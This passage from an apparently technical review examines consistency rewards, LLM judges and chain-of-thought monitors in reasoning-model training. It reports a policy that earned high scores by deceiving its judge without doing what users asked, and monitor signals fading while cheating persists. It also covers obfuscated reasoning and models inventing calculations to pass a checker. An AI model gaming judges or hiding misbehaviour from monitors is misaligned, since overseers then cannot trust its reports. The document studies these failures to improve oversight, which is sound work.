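A consistency checker shouldn't copy this directly, because a judge that solves the problem and compares answers is grading correctness. The equivalent for consistency is to read the trace's conclusion with the answer hidden, as CLARity's judge does. This method doesn't stop reasoning that is vague or fitted to the answer, because in both cases the trace's stated conclusion matches the answer.

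Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate accuracy, which applies to consistency too. If c is the true consistency rate, a is the false-alarm rate and F is the false-pass rate, then:

reported rate − true rate = (1 − c) × F − c × a

The right-hand side can't exceed 1 − c, the true mismatch rate. In Zhou's experiment about 80 per cent of the answers were wrong, which left a lot of room for overstatement. In CLARity's law experiment with the answer reward alone, 31 per cent of responses had mismatches, so a consistency score could overstate true consistency by at most 31 points. A model that is already mostly consistent leaves much less room, unless training makes more of its responses inconsistent.

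### High marks from an independent judge

Scoring a trained model with a judge that took no part in the training can fail as a safeguard, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the independent judge of how well a response served the user's request. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9, then used those judges to reward three other models. Some of the Qwen3 judges wrote out reasoning before giving a score, and others gave the score directly.

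The policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b.

One of the most successful policies under a reasoning judge, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, earned its high scores by deceiving the judge. The scores alone therefore do not show that reasoning judges solved the problem. In all of the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected, the policy deceived the judge without doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times, but the judge still did not catch this behaviour. The policy also deceived GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. That win rate placed the policy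 just behind OpenAI's o3 on a widely used benchmark.

Agreement on a fixed set of test cases did not predict which judges would work well in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and 89.7 when it also received a scoring guide for each request. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored only 85.9, yet the policy trained with it was the one that later earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b. This qualifies Wang's finding that better judges hold up better, because a judge's initial quality doesn't guarantee how well it will work once a policy has adapted to it.

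These judges rated overall quality, which gives a policy more ways to pass than a narrow question about which option a trace supports. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on a second model to confirm that consistency improved. The evidence for CLARity's gains comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, and the evidence for those of Cao and colleagues' NLI-based reward comes from GPT-5's. In both cases, people should also count the mismatches in a random sample of the trained model's responses.

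### Rewards that depend on what the reasoning reveals

Other developers have trained models with monitors that read the reasoning and lower the reward when they find signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task. The main risk, which Baker and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, is that the visible signs can fade faster than the misbehaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises this risk and reports new experiments showing that training runs with equally low monitor scores can differ greatly in how often the model misbehaves. Developers therefore also need to check the behaviour itself.

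*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe, even if the monitor never reads the reasoning. A developer who gives up a consistency reward therefore can't assume that training will leave the reasoning unaffected.

But letting a grader see the reasoning does not always do noticeable damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that language models that contributed to the reward had access to the reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs, and that Anthropic has also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that its accidental grading had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

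Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how material added to a prompt, such as a suggested answer, affected their response. All three training methods generally made this influence easier for a monitor to detect.

The improvement is hard to measure because a model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 80 per cent of the time with the suggestion and 40 per cent without it. Then at least half of those answers are due to the suggestion. If the monitor detects an influence in 60 per cent of them, it could be catching all the answers that the suggestion caused, or as few as 20 per cent of them. Fu and colleagues therefore report a score for each end of the range. On one task the upper score rose by 12.45 points after training while the lower one fell by 6.22,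 so even the direction of the change was uncertain.

They also had a language model screen the training examples for one of their methods, partly to find reasoning that was inconsistent with the answer. This is safer than using a consistency checker as a reward, because the set of examples is fixed and doesn't change in response to the checker during training. The checker's mistakes still affect which examples the model learns from.

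### Where a consistency reward fits

According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards on reasoning that align with the outcome reward, are independent of it, or conflict with it. When the two conflict, training can stop the model from discussing an unwanted behaviour without removing the behaviour. A consistency reward can be any of the three, depending on how the model reached its answer. The traces below are candid accounts of three ways to reach the right answer, B, in the train example.

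| How the model reached B | Candid trace | Likely verdict | Relation to the answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked out the time | "35 minutes after 15:40 is 16:15, so B." | Pass | Aligned |
| It copied a note in the prompt | "The note says B, so B." | Pass | Independent |
| It recognised B, although its working gave C | "My working gives 16:25, but B looks right, so B." | Depends on the checker's rules | In conflict if the checker flags it |

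The two rewards are also aligned when the model works out the right time but answers C, since correcting the answer raises both.

The copied answer shows how a consistency reward differs from a monitor for misbehaviour. The monitor would penalise the model for admitting that it used the note. A consistency checker would pass the same trace, because the answer follows from it. The checker would also pass an invented calculation that leads to B, so it gives the model no reason to hide or mention the note.

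Honesty and reward conflict when a candid trace would fail the check. If the checker flags a trace in which the model openly overrides its own working, the model can keep both rewards only by writing a calculation that reaches 16:15, whether or not it has learned to calculate better.

A consistency reward is therefore mostly aligned with the answer reward or independent of it, and is less likely to encourage concealment than a penalty for admitting misbehaviour. The checker can reduce the remaining conflict between the two rewards by accepting an answer that departs from the working if the model explains why in its trace. Zhao and colleagues' rule would accept such an answer because it depends only on the final judgement before the answer. Rules that also penalise thin reasoning would increase the conflict, since a model that knows the answer immediately would have to add steps it didn't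 use.

The other rewards in a training run also affect whether a model learns to pass without being consistent. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the reward model penalised responses that admitted using the forbidden solution. If a consistency reward were added, a model that couldn't solve the problem without that solution could satisfy both rewards only by inventing a calculation.
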